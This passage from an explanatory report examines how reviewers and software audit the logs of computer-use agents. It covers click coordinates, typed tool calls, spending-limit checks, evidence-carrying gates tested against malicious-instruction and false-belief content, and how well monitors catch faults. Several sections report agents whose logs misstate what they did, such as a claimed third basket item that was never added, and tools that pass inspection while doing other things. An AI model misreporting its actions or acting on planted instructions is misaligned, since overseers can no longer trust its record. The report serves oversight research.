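Like the bare clicks in the earlier office-computer example, `click(640, 252)` doesn't show which control the agent meant to press. A reviewer can't tell where on the screen the click landed, either, unless the log also gives the size of the screenshot the coordinates refer to. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes harnesses that resize screenshots for the model and convert its coordinates to desktop pixels before clicking. If the log records the model's coordinates from a screenshot 1280 pixels wide, the click landed at (960, 378) on a desktop 1920 pixels wide.

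Screenshots from before and after the click fill most of these gaps. The human reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had both when they looked for the first consequential error in a failed run, and *CUARewardBench* (2025) gives both to a model that judges single actions. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) collects part of this evidence automatically. The agent has to name the target window for each click or keystroke, and the reply includes a new screenshot of that window taken 0.8 seconds later, which is too early to show, for example, a payment confirmation that takes two seconds to load.

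An element number has a similar weakness, because it comes from a snapshot of the page. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes such references as stable enough for short sequences of actions, but they don't help someone reading the log a month later. The log should also include the element's label, such as "Pay now", which that reader can still understand.

Edits to files can be better documented than any of the four payments. A search-and-replace entry already includes the old text, but a fuzzy match may have replaced something slightly different, so the harness should log the text the editor actually replaced. It should do the same for edits by line range or function name, although Kim and colleagues point out that naming a function makes each change explicit and traceable.

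A script entry contains instructions, so the reviewer has to reconstruct their effects. If three Northwind invoices were due at 14:02:11, the script above paid all three. Rerunning it a month later would select different invoices, so the reviewer needs the invoice list as it was at the time of the original run, or the payment system's records.

A logged shell command doesn't prove that the corresponding process ran (Wong and Chen, 2026, *ExecWeave*). The agent's log can also miss effects, such as a file changed by a program that the command started. The operating system can record those effects but not which agent or tool call was responsible. ExecWeave collects both records and links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. It can still link the wrong process if the real one finished between two observations while a similar one was running, because the similar one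 is then the only candidate. Observing processes in this way made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer.

A reviewer also has to interpret the operating system's record, because listing one folder can produce several low-level system calls, according to *Tether* (2026). *Tether*'s monitor groups reads of unmodified system folders under one label and keeps exact paths for everything else. For each changed file, it records which program changed it and which program started that program. This would be good evidence about the deletion of old logs in the earlier example. For a payment, the record would probably show a connection to the payment service but not the invoice number.

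### Which rules software can enforce

Suppose the company lets the agent pay up to 500 euros without asking anyone. For the typed call, the harness compares `amount` with 500 before it runs the tool. This works only if the tool requires an amount and rejects the payment when the invoice shows a different one. If the call were just `approve_payment(invoice=2093)`, the harness would have no amount to compare.

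When an agent clicks a button, the harness has to determine that the button makes a payment and then find the amount on the page. An invoice might show a subtotal of 450 and a total of 540. If the spending limit were between the two, a harness that read the subtotal would wrongly let the payment through.

The script's payment amounts aren't known until it runs. The simplest solution is to put the check inside `pay`, so that every payment gets the same comparison however the script chose the invoices. The script must then have no other route to the payment service. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that checks on an agent's tool calls can't observe the effects of shell commands and the programs they start. Some coding harnesses parse shell commands before deciding whether to permit them, which Barbaste and colleagues call syntax-aware command permissioning, but parsing doesn't reveal an amount that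 a program hasn't calculated yet.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested eight automatic rules on the logs of a simulated support desk with seven typed tools. A program inserted one fault into each of a set of correct runs, producing 50 examples of each of six faults. The rules caught every refund of an unauthorised amount, every refund issued without an eligibility check, every invented product code and every run that stopped too early. They caught none of the 50 replies that contained an invented promise to the customer, because none of them checked the replies.

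The rules also missed all 50 runs that looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the agent to use the tools in a fixed sequence, and it caught all 50. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed. A limit on an amount is easier to state correctly than a required sequence of steps, because an agent can often do a job in more than one sequence.

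Even a limit on a typed amount can be too narrow. A limit of 500 euros per payment allows three payments of 400 euros, so a company that wants to limit the total needs a rule that adds up earlier payments.

### Requiring evidence before an action

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, try to make clicks as checkable as typed calls. Their "evidence-carrying" agents may propose any action, but the harness doesn't accept the model's own text as evidence that the action is justified. Before an agent can click, type, open a web address, send a message or extract data, other software must confirm three or four facts listed for that action.

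| Action | Facts to confirm |
|---|---|
| Click | An element with this label is at this position; the label fits the task; the label comes from a safe source |
| Send an email | The recipient is trusted; the user intended this content; the attachment is allowed |

The process has four steps.

1. The model proposes an action, and the harness looks up the facts it requires.
2. Separate programs read the page's element tree, its accessibility tree and the text in the screenshot. For each fact they can confirm, they issue a certificate with the value, its position and source, the program that checked it, a confidence score and the time.
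3. A gate compares the certificates with the list. It allows the action if they cover every fact. If some evidence is missing but the action is reversible, it asks the user. If the evidence contradicts the action or a required source is missing, it blocks the action.
4. The harness logs the decision and the evidence.

The researchers built 200 tasks, 140 of them unsafe. Half of the unsafe tasks used content with malicious instructions, and the other half used content that gave the agent a false belief, for example about whose website it was on. The gate let none of the 140 unsafe actions through, and the agent completed all 60 legitimate tasks. In 120 further tasks in a real browser, no unsafe action got through either, but only 85.7% of the legitimate tasks succeeded. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 judged whether actions were safe and allowed 99% of the unsafe ones. After several rounds of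 deliberation, it still allowed 79%, and only 71% of legitimate tasks succeeded.

Even with no failures in 140 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.7%. The result also depends on cross-checking, since 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs succeeded when the gate consulted only one source of evidence. In a much larger test, with 7,488 tasks, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the certificates were correct, so they tested the gate but not the programs that supply its evidence. None of the tests measured ordinary mistakes, such as a badly aimed click on a harmless page.

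The facts also have to be the right ones. When GPT-5.4 drafted lists for 12 other tools, it found, by a strict count, only 46% of the facts experts had listed. Corrections and an expert's review raised this to 100%. The published list for a click doesn't include an amount, so a click on the right "Pay now" button could pass even if the invoice were for 4,800 euros. A developer could add the amount, since the certificates can cover a field in a document.

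A reviewer could learn much more from the log than from `click(640, 252)`, because the log would include the button's label and position, the source of each piece of evidence, and why the gate allowed the click.

### How well reviewers spot wrong actions

No published study seems to have compared how well people or models spot the same wrong actions in logs of clicks, scripts and typed calls. The claim that logs of typed calls are easier to audit therefore rests mostly on the argument above about what each entry contains. Related studies have instead varied how much of a run the reviewer sees, or how software displays it.

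In Mohammadi's support desk, four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small open model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the correct versions just as often. When the same model saw a log of every typed call and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. A smaller model with the same log and instructions flagged all the correct runs too, so a good log is of little use to a model that can't interpret it well. Even the larger model rarely flagged invented promises in the replies.

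More evidence doesn't always help a reviewer. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o mini could detect unwanted side effects in web agents' runs. The model saw the agent's actions and reasoning, plus the final page as an accessibility tree, a screenshot, both or neither. It found 71% of the runs with side effects with the tree alone, 32% with the screenshot alone and 76% with neither. In every condition, only about 7% of its warnings were right, so it found more cases mainly by flagging more runs. GPT-4o mini is old, and a current model would probably do better.

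People also have trouble judging an agent's work from its record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the last study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using either the standard log with screenshots or a new display that linked the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to the log. They were right 73% of the time with the standard log and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But a clearer display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display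 and 3.6 with the standard log.

In an earlier study in the series, participants justified accepting wrong answers by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Programmers can miss errors even with the finished code in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, even though they knew the tests covered only basic functions. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%.

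Structured logs make it easier to find out what happened. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) asked models questions about long agent runs, such as which files the agent had used. Scores were 0.85 to 0.87 with a structured summary and about 0.48 with the raw log. Much of the gap comes from differences in the information the models were given, because the researchers designed the questions and the summary together, and the models saw only the end of each raw log. In *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*, Zhang and Agrawala (2026) reformatted the logs for a model that reviewed past runs and wrote advice for later ones. The agents' success rates rose by 1.1 to 4.2 points, and the reviewing model read 46% to 66% fewer tokens. Neither study measured whether the reader spotted a wrong action.

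### What a tidy log can hide

A typed call can look correct and still do something else. `approve_payment` might take the supplier's bank account from an outdated record and send the 480 euros there. *AgentKernel* (2026) warns that a malicious tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then start other programs or open unrelated files. It proposes working out what the call should need and having the operating system block everything else. That would stop the tool from opening unrelated files, but it wouldn't catch an outdated account number in a record the tool is supposed to read.

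Logs in plain English can also misreport what an agent did. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a preliminary study in which the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one in the screenshot. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a participant who ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed all three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Reading the basket's contents after the last step would have exposed the error. Similarly, a payment tool can fetch and log both the invoice and the bank transfer after it pays.

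The more work a tool does in one call, the less its log entry shows. If `pay_due_invoices(supplier="Northwind")` returns "done", the entry contains less information than a script for the same job, which would at least include the rule for choosing invoices. The tool should return a line for each payment, with the invoice, amount and account.

People may not read a longer log. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could work out afterwards what an agent had done, but how closely they monitored it depended partly on time and fatigue. Agents also overlook evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. Automatic labels could direct reviewers to the runs that need attention, but one label is rarely enough.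 In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted results. Labels for whether the final answer was right, whether the agent had visibly rechecked the result and whether the fault had spread often conflicted.

A complete and accurate log entry still doesn't explain why the agent chose its target. Suppose the owner wanted to pay invoice 2039 and the agent paid 2093. The log correctly records a payment of invoice 2093, so the reviewer needs the owner's request to spot the mistake. To find the cause, the reviewer also needs to know where the agent got the number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes similar failures with different original errors. In 44 failed runs, a checking step had approved something wrong. The original error was a bad decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in another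 16, and a garbled handoff between agents, a misread observation or a faulty brief in the rest. If the harness logged the source of each argument, such as the search result and row that contained 2093, the reviewer could see whether the agent had picked the wrong row or whether the number had no source at all.
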